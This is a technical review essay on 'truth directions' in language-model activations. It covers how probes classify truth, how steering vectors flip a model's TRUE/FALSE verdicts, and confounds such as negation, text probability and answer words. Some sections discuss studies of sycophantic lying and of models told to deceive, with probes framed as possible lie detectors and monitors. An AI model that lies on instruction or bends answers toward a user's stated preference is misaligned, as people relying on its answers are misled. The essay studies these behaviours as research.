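A direction learned from affirmative statements can rank negated statements almost completely backwards. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) computed such a direction at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on facts that were not used to compute it. Its AUC, the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, was 0.98 for affirmative statements and 0.08 for negated ones, so it ranked false negated statements above true ones 92% of the time. The general direction reached an AUC of 0.95 on the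 negated statements.

The cosine between t_A and t_N in this model was −0.415. If the two vectors are equally long, p is about 1.6 times as long as g, and adding t_A would move a false negated statement in the wrong direction by 41.5% of the gap. Adding g would move both affirmative and negated statements in the right direction, but only 29% of the way, so an experimenter would have to multiply g by about 3.4 to cover the whole gap.

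The direction also depends on how one combines affirmative and negated statements. Vicidomini mixed pairs of both kinds and extracted the dominant direction of their true–false differences, which was almost exactly p (cosine 0.96) and had little overlap with g (0.16). That method finds the largest differences regardless of sign, so opposite contributions from the two kinds don't cancel. They do cancel in a difference of means from equal numbers of both kinds, which leaves g.

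### What negation predicts for steering

The geometry doesn't settle what would happen to the verdict, because that depends on which part the later layers use. There are at least two possibilities:

- The later layers take polarity into account and interpret p accordingly. Adding t_A where p dominates should then make the model more confident that a false negated statement is FALSE.
- The later layers respond only to g. Since t_A contains some g, adding it should push every statement towards TRUE, including the negated ones.

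An experiment could distinguish them by computing a direction from cities and adding it to the model's activations on neg_cities. Neither Marks and Tegmark nor Du and colleagues report this test. Marks and Tegmark steered only affirmative Spanish statements, and Du and colleagues used negated statements for patching but not for adding directions. Vicidomini's figures for negated statements are for classification.

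Some indirect evidence supports the second possibility. The sets cities and neg_cities have the same size, so their combined difference of means is g. In LLaMA-2-13B, this combined direction steered judgments of the Spanish statements somewhat better than the direction from cities alone. If p had caused much of the steering effect, removing it should have weakened the effect. But the Spanish statements were affirmative, and the number comparisons gave the opposite result in the same model, so this evidence is far from conclusive. A proper test would also need a model that already judges negated statements well, which rules out the base version of OLMo 2 because it answered "False" to nearly all negated city statements.

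### Directions of different generality

Negation is only one way in which statements can differ. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues propose that a model contains many truth directions at once, from ones that work in every domain to ones that work in a single domain. They tested this first by classification, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B. Their material included five types of truth:

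- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical, such as simple inferences
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical, concerning whether an action is wrong

Probes trained on any one of these types worked well on the others but almost completely failed on two kinds of lying, with an AUC of about 0.55. In the first, which Ying and colleagues call sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to a science question because a user with an expert biography prefers a different one. In the second, the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements, and Ying and colleagues count the true ones as lies. A probe trained on this second kind had an AUC of 0.28 on the ordinary types of truth, well below chance.

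However, a probe trained on all domains together did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. So a single direction can classify all of these domains well, even though training on one domain usually doesn't find it.

Post-training contributed to the failure on sycophantic lying. Probes trained on four of the ordinary types detected sycophantic lying with an AUC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the post-trained versions. This qualifies the finding that post-training preserves the truth direction. Post-training seems to preserve the direction for factual statements but move sycophantic lying further from it.

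To separate general directions from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP (the letters stand for iterative nullspace projection):

1. Train a probe on all domains together and keep its direction.
2. Remove that direction from the activations and train a new probe on what is left. Repeat this several times. Each new direction is perpendicular to the previous ones.
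3. Remove all these general directions, then train probes in the same way on one domain at a time.

They also removed directions that only some domains share before turning to single domains. The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the domain. Most of the directions from the last step classified their own domain well but were close to chance on the others.

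Many truth directions appear to be shared by several domains but not all. After the information that predicts one type of truth was erased, probes for the remaining types still worked on their own domains, but they stopped transferring to some domains while still transferring to others. A model fitted to these results gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains.

### Steering with general and specific directions

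Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-8B with 14 specific directions and one general one. They used 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions with verified answers. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong answer of the same type, for instance another person's name, and measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction decreased it by 0.07. The specific direction for sycophancy, however, decreased it even more than the general one did. The paper concludes that general directions may be enough for monitoring a model, but that steering seems to require specific ones.

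These effects are very small. A change of 0.05 multiplies the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong answer's by e^0.05, or about 1.05. If the correct answer was 10 times as likely as the wrong one, this change would make it 10.5 times as likely, and the general direction would make it 9.3 times as likely. The effects were largest where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. So the intervention mostly changed how confident the model was, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't reliably flip answers.

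By contrast, Du and colleagues almost completely reversed the Llama assistant's verdict on the false statement that Paris is in China, a shift of about 8 or more in the same logarithmic units. Their vector was also fairly general, since it came from several datasets. Why did the general direction in the other study fail?

One difference is that Du and colleagues asked the model to judge whether a complete statement is true, whereas the SimpleQA test measures how likely the model is to produce a particular name or date. A model could use its internal judgment of a statement when asked about it, but not when choosing its own answer.

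The vectors also came from different material. Du and colleagues combined five sets of factual statements, while the general direction in Ying and colleagues' SimpleQA test also had to cover sycophancy. Ying and colleagues suspect that this mixture explains the harm. If so, the problem would be the material they included rather than the direction being general.

The method used to find a direction also matters. Ying and colleagues chose logistic regression for their probes because it classified best across domains. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that directions chosen for classification often steer much worse than the difference of means. Removing earlier directions before fitting each new one could move the later ones even further from the difference of means. Comparing these directions with differences of means for the same domains would show whether generality or the type of direction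 is responsible.

Finally, the push was probably weak. Ying and colleagues added their directions at one layer with a multiplier of −2. They don't explain the negative sign, but the directions may point towards falsehood, as they would in a lie detector. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) steered the same 8B assistant with difference-of-means vectors of length 1. Strengths of 10 to 15, applied at layers 12 to 15, worked best and switched the model's answer in nearly every case on most datasets. If the directions in the SimpleQA test also have length 1, the push in that test was between an eighth and a fifth as strong.

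Because the experiments differ in so many ways, the SimpleQA result doesn't undermine the transfer between factual topics. It is better evidence that a direction may classify well in every domain yet be nearly useless for steering, at least at low strength.

### Perpendicular probes need not mean perpendicular truths

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a study by Azizian and colleagues (2025) that found truth directions from different tasks to be nearly perpendicular. A steering vector perpendicular to the difference between true and false statements in a new task would not move false statements towards true ones. But the study compared probe directions, which can differ even when the differences of means are the same, so its result does not necessarily mean that steering would fail on a new task.

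Extending the two-dimensional example from the previous section shows how steering can transfer between tasks even when classification transfers badly. In that example, the difference of means was d = (2, 0) and the noise lay mostly along one diagonal, so the best classifier had weights (1.1, −0.9). If a second task has the same d but its noise lies mostly along the other diagonal, its best classifier has weights (1.1, 0.9). The cosine between the two classifiers is only 0.20, and the first classifies just 60% of the second task's statements correctly, compared with 77% on its own task. Because d is the same, adding it works equally well in both tasks.

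The cosine isn't a reliable guide to the transfer of classification either. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the two. Ying and colleagues replaced the cosine with a version that takes account of how the activations vary:

uᵀΣw / √(uᵀΣu · wᵀΣw)

Here u and w are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test data. This measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The close fit is not very surprising, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, and a probe whose scores closely track those of a good classifier will also classify well. The formula doesn't measure whether adding u would change the model's answers.

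Vicidomini uses classification results to argue that the truth direction varies with the material. On a mixture of CounterFact and TruthfulQA, a single direction had an AUC of 0.64, compared with 0.84 for a full probe. On CounterFact alone, the AUCs were closer, at 0.79 and 0.85. But a single direction also reached only 0.66 on TruthfulQA alone, so much of the drop may come from TruthfulQA's difficulty rather than from the mixing.

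### Adding a passage rotates the direction

The direction can also change for the same statement. Adarsh and colleagues had four post-trained models affirm or deny a statement, with or without a relevant passage, such as a fact-check or a film synopsis, in the prompt. For each statement, they subtracted the activation before a false answer from the activation before a true one. They measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it.

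In all four models, the vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. The angle between them was smallest, though never zero, around layer 15 in the Llama and Mistral models and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. After that it stayed level or grew, depending on the dataset. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training rotated the vector more than passages that agreed with it.

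If two truth vectors have the same length and form an angle φ, adding one moves the activation along the other by cos φ of that length, which is half at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. A vector computed without a passage should therefore work best in the middle layers and worst when the passage conflicts with the model's knowledge. The problem is probably smaller than these angles suggest, because Adarsh and colleagues measured them for individual statements and then averaged. The angles therefore reflect features peculiar to each statement, which would largely cancel in a difference of means.

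The vectors that Du and colleagues computed from bare statements still worked in prompts with four solved examples, so a few such examples evidently don't rotate the direction too far. But those examples contained no evidence about the statement being judged.

Adarsh and colleagues also steered the models in both conditions. In three of the four models, the vectors switched nearly all answers with the passage present. Qwen3-4B was less consistent, and the vectors switched only 11% of its answers with contradicting passages. The researchers computed and tested each vector on the same dataset and reported the two conditions separately, so we can't tell from these results whether a vector computed without a passage still flips the answer when the passage is present.

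## Is there only one direction that flips the answer?

More than one direction may be able to flip a model's verdict. Yu and colleagues searched for up to five perpendicular directions that each flip the answer, and found them in their larger models. But they optimized these directions to change the answer, so it's less clear whether each one has anything to do with truth.

### Searching for a cone

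The method comes from *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), which used it to find several directions that control whether a model refuses a request. The aim is to find a cone, which is the set of all mixtures of some vectors v₁ to v_k with no negative weights:

λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λ_k v_k, where every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one is above 0

The vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Their weights can't be negative, because if adding v₁ pushes the answer towards "Yes", adding −v₁ should push it towards "No". The combinations of two vectors therefore fill a quarter of a plane.

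Yu and colleagues leave the model itself unchanged and adjust the vectors by gradient descent. They minimize a weighted sum of three losses:

- **Addition:** −log P(Yes) for false statements with the vector added. This is small when the model calls them true.
- **Removal:** −log(1 − P(Yes)) for true statements after removing the vector's direction from the activations. This is small when the model calls them false.
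- **Retention:** the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions with and without the intervention, over 30 tokens of its responses to unrelated instructions. This is small when other text stays the same.

They ran the search on post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 (3B, 7B and 14B) and Gemma-2 (2B and 9B), using curated statements about cities, chemical symbols and animal classes. The models could only answer "Yes" or "No". To test each cone, they drew 64 random mixtures of its vectors and averaged their answer switching rates (the share of correct answers that became wrong).

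| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98.6% | 45.1% | 67.2% | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 43.1% | 27.1% |

A single direction switches nearly every answer in all five models. With five dimensions, the three larger models stay above 97%, while Qwen 3B falls to 65% and Gemma 2B to 27%. (The paper labels the one-dimensional column "DIM", for difference in means, although its text describes a trained direction. It isn't clear which of the two the figures belong to.)

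Yu and colleagues take this to mean that larger models have room for cones with more dimensions. Qwen 3B's rate doesn't fit that neatly, because it drops to 45% with two dimensions and then climbs to 79% with four. Any two vectors of a four-dimensional cone span a two-dimensional one. If the four-dimensional cone works for most of its mixtures, there is probably a better two-dimensional cone than the one the search found. So the rates depend on both the model and how well the optimization went.

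### Where it works, and what else it changes

Yu and colleagues chose a layer by training single directions throughout each model, at each of the last five token positions. Directions at the last token, 60% to 75% of the way through the model, worked best, and the success rate dropped sharply in the final layers. Marks and Tegmark had added their vectors much earlier in LLaMA-2-13B, between 20% and 35% of its depth. They added them at the end of the statement, where a vector is less likely to merely promote an answer word.

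Removing the directions had little effect on unrelated text. On 200 general instructions, it changed the predictions by an average KL divergence of 0.026 to 0.045 in four models. There is no figure for Qwen 3B. For comparison, changing the probabilities of two possible next words from 50% each to 62% and 38% gives a divergence of about 0.03.

However, the training minimized this quantity, and Yu and colleagues discarded cones with vectors that exceeded 0.1. They also picked instructions unlikely to involve factual disputes, such as summarizing or rewriting a text, so a vector that changed the answer to every yes-or-no question could still pass.

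### Perpendicular vectors can have the same effect

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* warns that perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent under intervention, so finding five of them doesn't establish five independent mechanisms. Suppose that the later layers respond only to the first of two coordinates. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but adding either one raises the first coordinate by 1, so they change the answer equally. Their non-negative mixtures also raise it, which gives a two-dimensional cone of directions that change the answer, even though the answer depends on only one direction.

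The same can happen with more vectors. The squared cosines between a set of perpendicular vectors and any single direction add up to at most 1, so five perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine of 1/√5, or about 0.45, with the same direction. Adding one of them would then have about 45% of the effect of adding a vector of equal length along that direction, and a larger multiplier could make up the difference.

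Testing random mixtures makes it hard to rule out that only one direction matters. When the weights are uniformly distributed, a random mixture of five vectors has an average cosine of about 0.87 with the equal-weight mixture, so most of the 64 samples point in fairly similar directions. If only the equal-weight direction mattered, removing a typical sample would still remove about three quarters (0.87²) of the activation's component along that direction. The training does push each vector to work alone, but we can't check whether each one does because the table of switching rates gives only averages over mixtures.

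Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue more generally in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that different vectors can have the same effect on a model's outputs. For small interventions, adding a vector v changes the outputs by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each output is to each coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, so we can't tell from behaviour alone which one the model itself uses.

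Their experiments support this less well than the algebra does. They added random perpendicular vectors to a working truthfulness vector in a Llama and a Qwen model, and an automatic classifier scored the texts almost the same (a difference of about 0.09 standard deviations). But the working vector was still being applied, so the test doesn't show that a perpendicular vector could replace it. In a separate comparison, the perpendicular vector changed Qwen's raw next-token scores slightly more than the truthfulness vector did (118 against 113).

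### A vector can pass the test without carrying truth

Vectors that contain no information about truth can also satisfy the training objective. Suppose, for example, that every true statement has the activation (3, 3), every false one has (1, 3), and the model answers "Yes" when the two coordinates add up to more than 5. Only the first coordinate distinguishes true from false, since the second is always 3.

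| Direction | False statement after adding 2 × the direction | True statement after removing the direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | (3, 3), sum 6: Yes | (0, 3), sum 3: No |
| (0, 1) | (1, 5), sum 6: Yes | (3, 0), sum 3: No |
| Equal mixture | (2.4, 4.4), sum 6.8: Yes | (0, 0), sum 0: No |

Adding or removing the second coordinate flips every answer, because the model's threshold is set for that coordinate's usual value. Every non-negative mixture of the two vectors also flips every answer, so they form a cone with a 100% switching rate, even though one of them is useless for telling true from false.

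Something like this may have happened in Gemma-2-9B. Yu and colleagues measured the cosine between each of their vectors and the difference of means. It was 0.12 to 0.23 for the first vector of each cone with two or more dimensions, and zero up to rounding error for all the other vectors. They take this to suggest that the difference of means captures only one aspect of truth and that the other vectors encode additional structure.

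But if a vector is perpendicular to the difference of means, true and false statements have the same average along it. By the theorem from *LEACE*, a linear probe that sees only those coordinates then can't beat a constant guess in expected loss. The additional vectors would therefore contain no linearly readable truth signal, provided that Yu and colleagues computed the difference of means at the same layer and on comparable prompts. (They could still encode truth nonlinearly.)

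The cosines are also suspiciously close to zero. They are below 10⁻⁸, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-9B's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.017. The search procedure probably forced the vectors to be perpendicular to the difference of means, although the paper doesn't describe such a constraint. If so, the lack of overlap comes from the procedure and isn't a finding about the model.

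An optimizer can also exploit this kind of vector in activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a direction that is the sum of two parts. The prompts differ along the first part, but no later layer responds to it. The second part could change the output, but it has the same value in both prompts. Patching along the sum transfers the difference to the second part, which activates a normally dormant pathway. The paper found such directions inside MLP layers and argues that patches to the residual stream, where Yu and colleagues intervene, are less prone to this problem.

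### What the switching rate leaves out

Yu and colleagues trained their vectors for both kinds of flip, but the switching rate covers only removal. Removing v has the same effect as removing −v, so the rate doesn't show whether a vector points towards truth or falsehood. In one Qwen model, the first vector of the two-dimensional cone has a cosine of −0.16 with the difference of means, so it points slightly towards falsehood.

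*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) introduced a common scale for interventions, which makes it easier to see how far removal overshoots the average false statement. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it is, 0 puts it midway between a statement and its opposite, and −1 gives it the opposite statement's value. In the earlier example with averages of 7 and 5, removal is a dose of −6 for a true statement and +6 for a false one, which pushes the false statement further in the direction it was already in. In the paper's experiments, which change the activations of single neurons, the response was close to linear between −1 and +1 and levelled off beyond −1. If removal flipped an answer at a dose of −6, that wouldn't mean it had merely deleted the truth signal.

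The paper also doesn't report a comparison with random vectors, though they probably wouldn't have done well. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA. Its error rate differed by 9.1 percentage points between the strongest pushes forward and backward along their direction, compared with 0.8 for a random vector and 0.3 for a perpendicular one. But their direction came from a probe, so this doesn't tell us how well a vector could do if it were optimized to change answers without encoding truth.

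A better check would be to train a cone on one topic, such as cities, and test it on another, such as animals. Yu and colleagues report no such result. When they write that cones generalize across architectures, they mean that separate searches succeeded in different models. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) did test transfer in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, where they studied how models keep an object's real colour apart from its colour in a painting or in someone's beliefs. They also optimized a subspace to switch the answer, and it still worked well above a random baseline on kinds of context it had not been trained on.

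However, when Yu and colleagues tried the same search on the sentiment of movie reviews, they found no meaningful cone. For toxicity, they couldn't find even one direction that worked well enough to provide training targets. So the fact that several directions can control the factual verdict is a real property of the larger models, even if we don't know what the directions represent.

### Directions that no one trained to flip an answer

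A flip is stronger evidence about truth when the vector comes from averages of true and false statements. The difference of means depends only on activations and labels, and its calculation never uses the model's answer. Adding it could therefore have failed, as the logistic-regression directions nearly did in LLaMA-2-13B. (Experimenters do choose the layer, and sometimes the strength, by looking at the effect, but that is a much weaker form of selection than optimizing thousands of numbers.)

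Results from vectors selected for classification don't suggest that many directions are equally good. The perpendicular directions in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* classified truth in different domains but barely changed the model's answers. When Cho and colleagues classified TruthfulQA answers as correct or incorrect in 11 models, the best number of dimensions was between two and eight, but it raised the AUC by only 0.02 to 0.07 over a single dimension. Vicidomini found that the signal lies on a single axis for facts a model knows well and spreads out as its knowledge declines. The statements Yu and colleagues used are about facts that models know well.

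Cho and colleagues also point out that removing one direction can succeed whether the underlying mechanism has one dimension or eight, so this test can't be used to count dimensions. To count them, they trained subspaces of different sizes so that swapping the activations inside them between correct and incorrect answers would flip the prediction. Performance peaked at one to five dimensions in the five models they tested. But it was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower with 32 dimensions, which is weak evidence for an upper limit of five. This search, too, optimizes for the flip.

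Ahmad and colleagues instead studied individual neurons in four models, including Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. A neuron in an MLP layer always writes along the same vector and varies only in strength, so it is a fixed direction. They first noticed the most important neurons because their activations separated true from false statements especially sharply. In both Gemma and Qwen, they replaced the activations of two such neurons with the values from the opposite statement. This reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 54% in Gemma and 55% in Qwen.

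On average, both models still preferred the correct answer after the neuron swap. The optimized directions switched nearly every answer in the same two models, but this involved removing a direction at every layer and position, whereas the neuron swap used values that occur naturally. Ahmad and colleagues also examined 81 directions further downstream across the four models, chosen because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. Of the 68 that responded reliably to changes in the main neurons, only 16 passed the signal on, and the other 52 counteracted it.

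## Is it truth that the intervention moves?

In the curated datasets, several other properties correlate with truth. A true statement is usually more probable as text than a false one, most people would agree with it, and a model asked to judge it is about to answer TRUE. A vector computed from such statements could represent any of these properties instead of truth and still flip the model's judgment.

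### Likely text

Marks and Tegmark tested how much text probability alone can explain, using a dataset called likely that contains 10,000 nonfactual texts. The original LLaMA-13B generated each text without a prompt, up to 100 tokens long. The last token is either the one the model ranked most probable or the one it ranked 100th. The ending doesn't make a statement true or false in either of these examples: a description of a market study about women's sweaters that breaks off at "demand outlook for" (likely), and a programmer's question that breaks off at "installed python 3.7 together" (unlikely).

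They computed directions from these texts in the same way as from true and false statements, and tested them on the same Spanish translations. The normalized indirect effects (NIEs) were:

| Direction from likely | 13B, false-to-true | 13B, true-to-false | 70B, false-to-true | 70B, true-to-false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

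A difference-of-means direction computed from text with no truth value moved the scores of false statements about 70% of the way to the ordinary score of true ones. Marks and Tegmark call this a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than truth probes. But for false-to-true flips in the 70B model, it beat three of the four difference-of-means directions computed from true and false statements, and all the logistic-regression and CCS directions.

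Marks and Tegmark attribute the result partly to the choice of test set. Among the Spanish statements, truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text correlate at 0.95, so probability is a close proxy for truth. The two solved examples in the prompt don't separate truth from probability either. The false one, "'Fruta' means 'goat'", is also improbable, and the true one, "'carne' means 'meat'", is also probable, so a model could follow their pattern by labeling probable statements TRUE. Marks and Tegmark still list as an open question why this direction steers so well when its probe classifies truth poorly.

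The probe fails mainly where truth and probability come apart:

| Dataset | Correlation of truth with log probability |
| --- | --- |
| sp_en_trans | 0.95 |
| cities | 0.85 |
| neg_cities | −0.63 |
| neg_sp_en_trans | −0.89 |

After "The city of Paris is not in", for instance, LLaMA-2-70B gives France the highest probability of any country, although completing the statement with "France" makes it false. On datasets of such statements, probes trained on the "likely" dataset do worse than chance.

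Combining cities with neg_cities strengthened the difference-of-means direction in the 13B model. This is the best evidence that truth directions carry more than probability, because truth and probability correlate with opposite signs in the two sets, so combining them should have canceled much of the probability signal.

The likely direction also had a larger false-to-true effect than true-to-false effect, whereas truth directions nearly always showed the reverse. In the 70B model, its two NIEs add up to 0.95, compared with 1.47 to 1.76 for the truth directions, so the average for false statements stayed below the average for true ones. A vector that just confused the model could have the same effect. For example, if the ordinary averages were −0.7 for false statements and +0.3 for true ones (invented numbers), bringing both to zero would give NIEs of 0.70 and 0.30.

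Confusion can't explain the 13B result, where the sum is 1.24. Vector length might explain some of it, because a difference of means keeps its natural length and the vector from the likely dataset could be longer. Steering negated statements would be a more informative test. A vector that makes "silla" and "chair" seem a more probable pair should push the verdict on "'silla' does not mean 'chair'" towards FALSE, whereas a vector that represents truth should push it towards TRUE.

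### The answer word

The model answers TRUE or FALSE right after the colon in "This statement is:". Subtracting the average activation at that colon after false statements from the average after true ones gives a vector that includes whatever makes TRUE more probable than FALSE. Adding this vector at the colon should flip the answer even if the model judges statements by some property other than truth, so the flip would be weak evidence that the vector represents truth.

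Marks and Tegmark largely avoid this problem because they computed their directions from statements without solved examples or a question, and added them several tokens before the answer. Laubrock's patching results support adding them at that position, at least for OLMo 2. When the statement came before the question, its activations still helped determine that model's verdict.

It is less clear whether Du and colleagues avoided the problem. Their directions apparently came from bare statements, but according to the main text of their paper, they measured at the last token of the input prompt and used prompts with four solved examples. If the main text is accurate, the directions probably contain some preparation of the answer, and their large effects are weaker evidence that the model represents truth.

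One way to separate truth from the answer is to have a model lie. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told post-trained models to assess statements either correctly or incorrectly. The table shows how often the answers were actually right:

| Model | Affirmative, told to be truthful | Affirmative, told to deceive | Negated, told to be truthful | Negated, told to deceive |
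| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 10% | 93% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98% | 16% | 95% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99% | 60% | 97% | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 92% | 89% | 61% |

Long and colleagues write that all their models readily follow the deceptive instruction, but Mistral mostly ignored it for affirmative statements. The probing experiments used the first two models, which did lie about most affirmative statements.

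The probes predicted the model's answer well under every instruction, using the activation at the last token before the answer. Their accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains when the model is told to lie, and that later layers only select the opposite word.

That doesn't follow from the probes. A separate probe was trained for each instruction and layer to predict the model's answer, so each may have found only the answer. If a model always lies, flipping the sign of a truth probe turns it into a probe for the model's answers. A better test would train a probe under the truthful instruction and apply it unchanged while the model lies. If the probe still sorted the statements by truth, it would have found something other than the answer.

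Other measurements in the paper suggest that the instruction affects the model's activations well before the final layers. Long and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which split each activation into many features, only a few of them active at a time. On average, the active features in Llama differed most between the truthful and deceptive instructions around layers 10 to 16. Features under the truthful and neutral instructions were much more similar, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. A direction measured at the last prompt token in those layers could therefore depend on the instruction as well as the statement.

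Lying would also make a good steering test. Suppose one computes a vector from bare statements and adds it to a false statement:

| What the vector carries | Model told to be truthful | Model told to lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | FALSE becomes TRUE | TRUE becomes FALSE |
| The answer TRUE | FALSE becomes TRUE | TRUE stays TRUE |

The two explanations predict the same result for a truthful model and opposite results for a lying model. Long and colleagues did not run any interventions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

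### Common belief and the step from premise to hypothesis

"The city of Tokyo is in Japan" is true, widely believed, and easy to verify. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their experiments can't separate these properties, a difficulty Levinstein and Herrmann had raised about truth probes in general. A direction might also represent what a person mentioned in the text would believe.

Common misconceptions can test whether a direction represents truth or popular belief, because the popular answer is false. Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B towards true answers on TruthfulQA, but they also computed their directions from that benchmark, so the result doesn't show what a direction computed from simple facts about cities represents. To find out, one would have to add the cities direction while the model processes popular misconceptions and true statements that few people believe.

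Another approach is to test whether the direction affects inference as truth should. If a model treats a premise as true, it should treat what follows from it as more likely to be true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this by moving a premise's representation along a truth direction and measuring whether the representation of a related hypothesis moved too.

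The dataset is EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions with supporting facts. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt gives two premises as correct: New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December is in its winter. The prompt ends with a hypothesis, such as "Answering the question with '(B) June' is incorrect". The premises support December as the answer and contradict June.

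The experiment on LLaMA-2-13B worked as follows:

1. Compute a truth direction from the activations at the end of hypotheses, by difference of means, logistic regression or contrast-consistent reflection (CCR, a variant of CCS).
2. Run the model on the premises and the hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14, subtract the direction from the activations of the premises, at the word "correct" and the period after it.
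3. Read the hypothesis's activation along the same direction and convert it into a probability.
4. Compare this probability with the one from an unaltered run.

To get the probability in step 3, they ran each hypothesis with both endings, "correct" and "incorrect", and combined the probe's outputs:

p = ½ (1 − p_incorrect + p_correct)

If the probe gives 0.8 for the version ending in "correct" and 0.3 for the other, the combined probability is 0.75.

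Moving the premises towards falsehood lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from them and raised the probability of hypotheses that contradicted them. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points, for hypotheses that followed from the premises. All vectors had the length of the difference of means, so vector length doesn't explain why logistic regression had a smaller effect than the difference of means and CCR.

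The experiment is less open to the answer-word objection because its outcome isn't a choice between TRUE and FALSE, but the objection still partly applies. The experimenters altered activations at the word "correct" and read the result at "correct" and "incorrect", so the vector might have made the premise resemble one labelled incorrect. However, true and false hypotheses can both end in "correct", which should remove much of that word's contribution from the difference of means. A vector that just spread "incorrectness" through the prompt should also have lowered all the hypotheses, but the contradicted ones rose.

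Ten points is a modest effect compared with that of changing the text itself. Schouten and colleagues also labelled the premises as incorrect in the text. In LLaMA-2-13B, this lowered the probability of hypotheses entailed by the premises from 0.86 to 0.58, measured with a difference-of-means probe trained on prompts with premises, and from 0.72 to 0.57 with a probe trained on prompts without premises. The intervention therefore achieved at most about a third to two thirds of this effect, depending on the probe.

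Irrelevant context also moved hypotheses along the truth direction. The researchers replaced the premises with random letters or with unrelated facts, and divided the size of the resulting change by the effect of the real premises. The table gives these ratios for the difference-of-means probes at the layers where they were most accurate in LLaMA-2-13B:

| Probe trained on | Random letters | Unrelated facts |
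| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts without premises | 1.48 | 1.20 |
| Prompts with premises | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With the first probe, nonsense strings such as "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk" shifted the hypotheses' readings along the direction more than the real premises did. These are absolute changes, so random movements up and down don't cancel. Even so, the readings clearly depend on more than truth.

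Schouten and colleagues also distinguish between two ways a model could use a premise, taking it at face value or relying on its own assessment of whether it is true. Post-training made the probe's readings in the later layers of OLMo-7B more sensitive to whether the text affirmed or negated the premise. The direction may thus partly represent what the text asserts rather than what is true.

### How a truth direction could arise in training

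*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that language models develop a truth direction because it helps them predict text, even though that text contains many falsehoods. False statements tend to occur near other false statements, so a model that has detected one should be less confident that the next statement will be correct.

They checked this in a collection of 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labeled events as having happened or not. Only 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. But two events from the same article were both labeled as not having happened about twice as often as chance would predict.

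To study the mechanism, they trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are the correct ones for their subjects. Otherwise, both are random. A wrong first attribute therefore tells the model that the second will be random too. With very many possible attributes, using this information reduces the average prediction loss by

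H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

If 99% of the sequences are true, the gain is only about 0.08 bits per sequence, yet the model still learned to use it.

In the simplest version, a single layer compares the first attribute with the one it has memorized. For a subject it adds the expected attribute and subtracts the subject. For an attribute it does the reverse. If every name stands for a vector of length 1, all perpendicular to each other, then "the capital of France is Paris" gives

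(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

while "the capital of France is Rome" gives

(Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome)

which has length 2. The model then rescales the whole activation to a fixed length, a step called normalization. Suppose the rest of the activation, including the prediction of the next attribute, has length 1 and is perpendicular to these terms. After the true statement, it keeps its length. After the false one, it shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, so the model predicts the next attribute less confidently. Normalization also makes true and false statements linearly separable, which they were not before.

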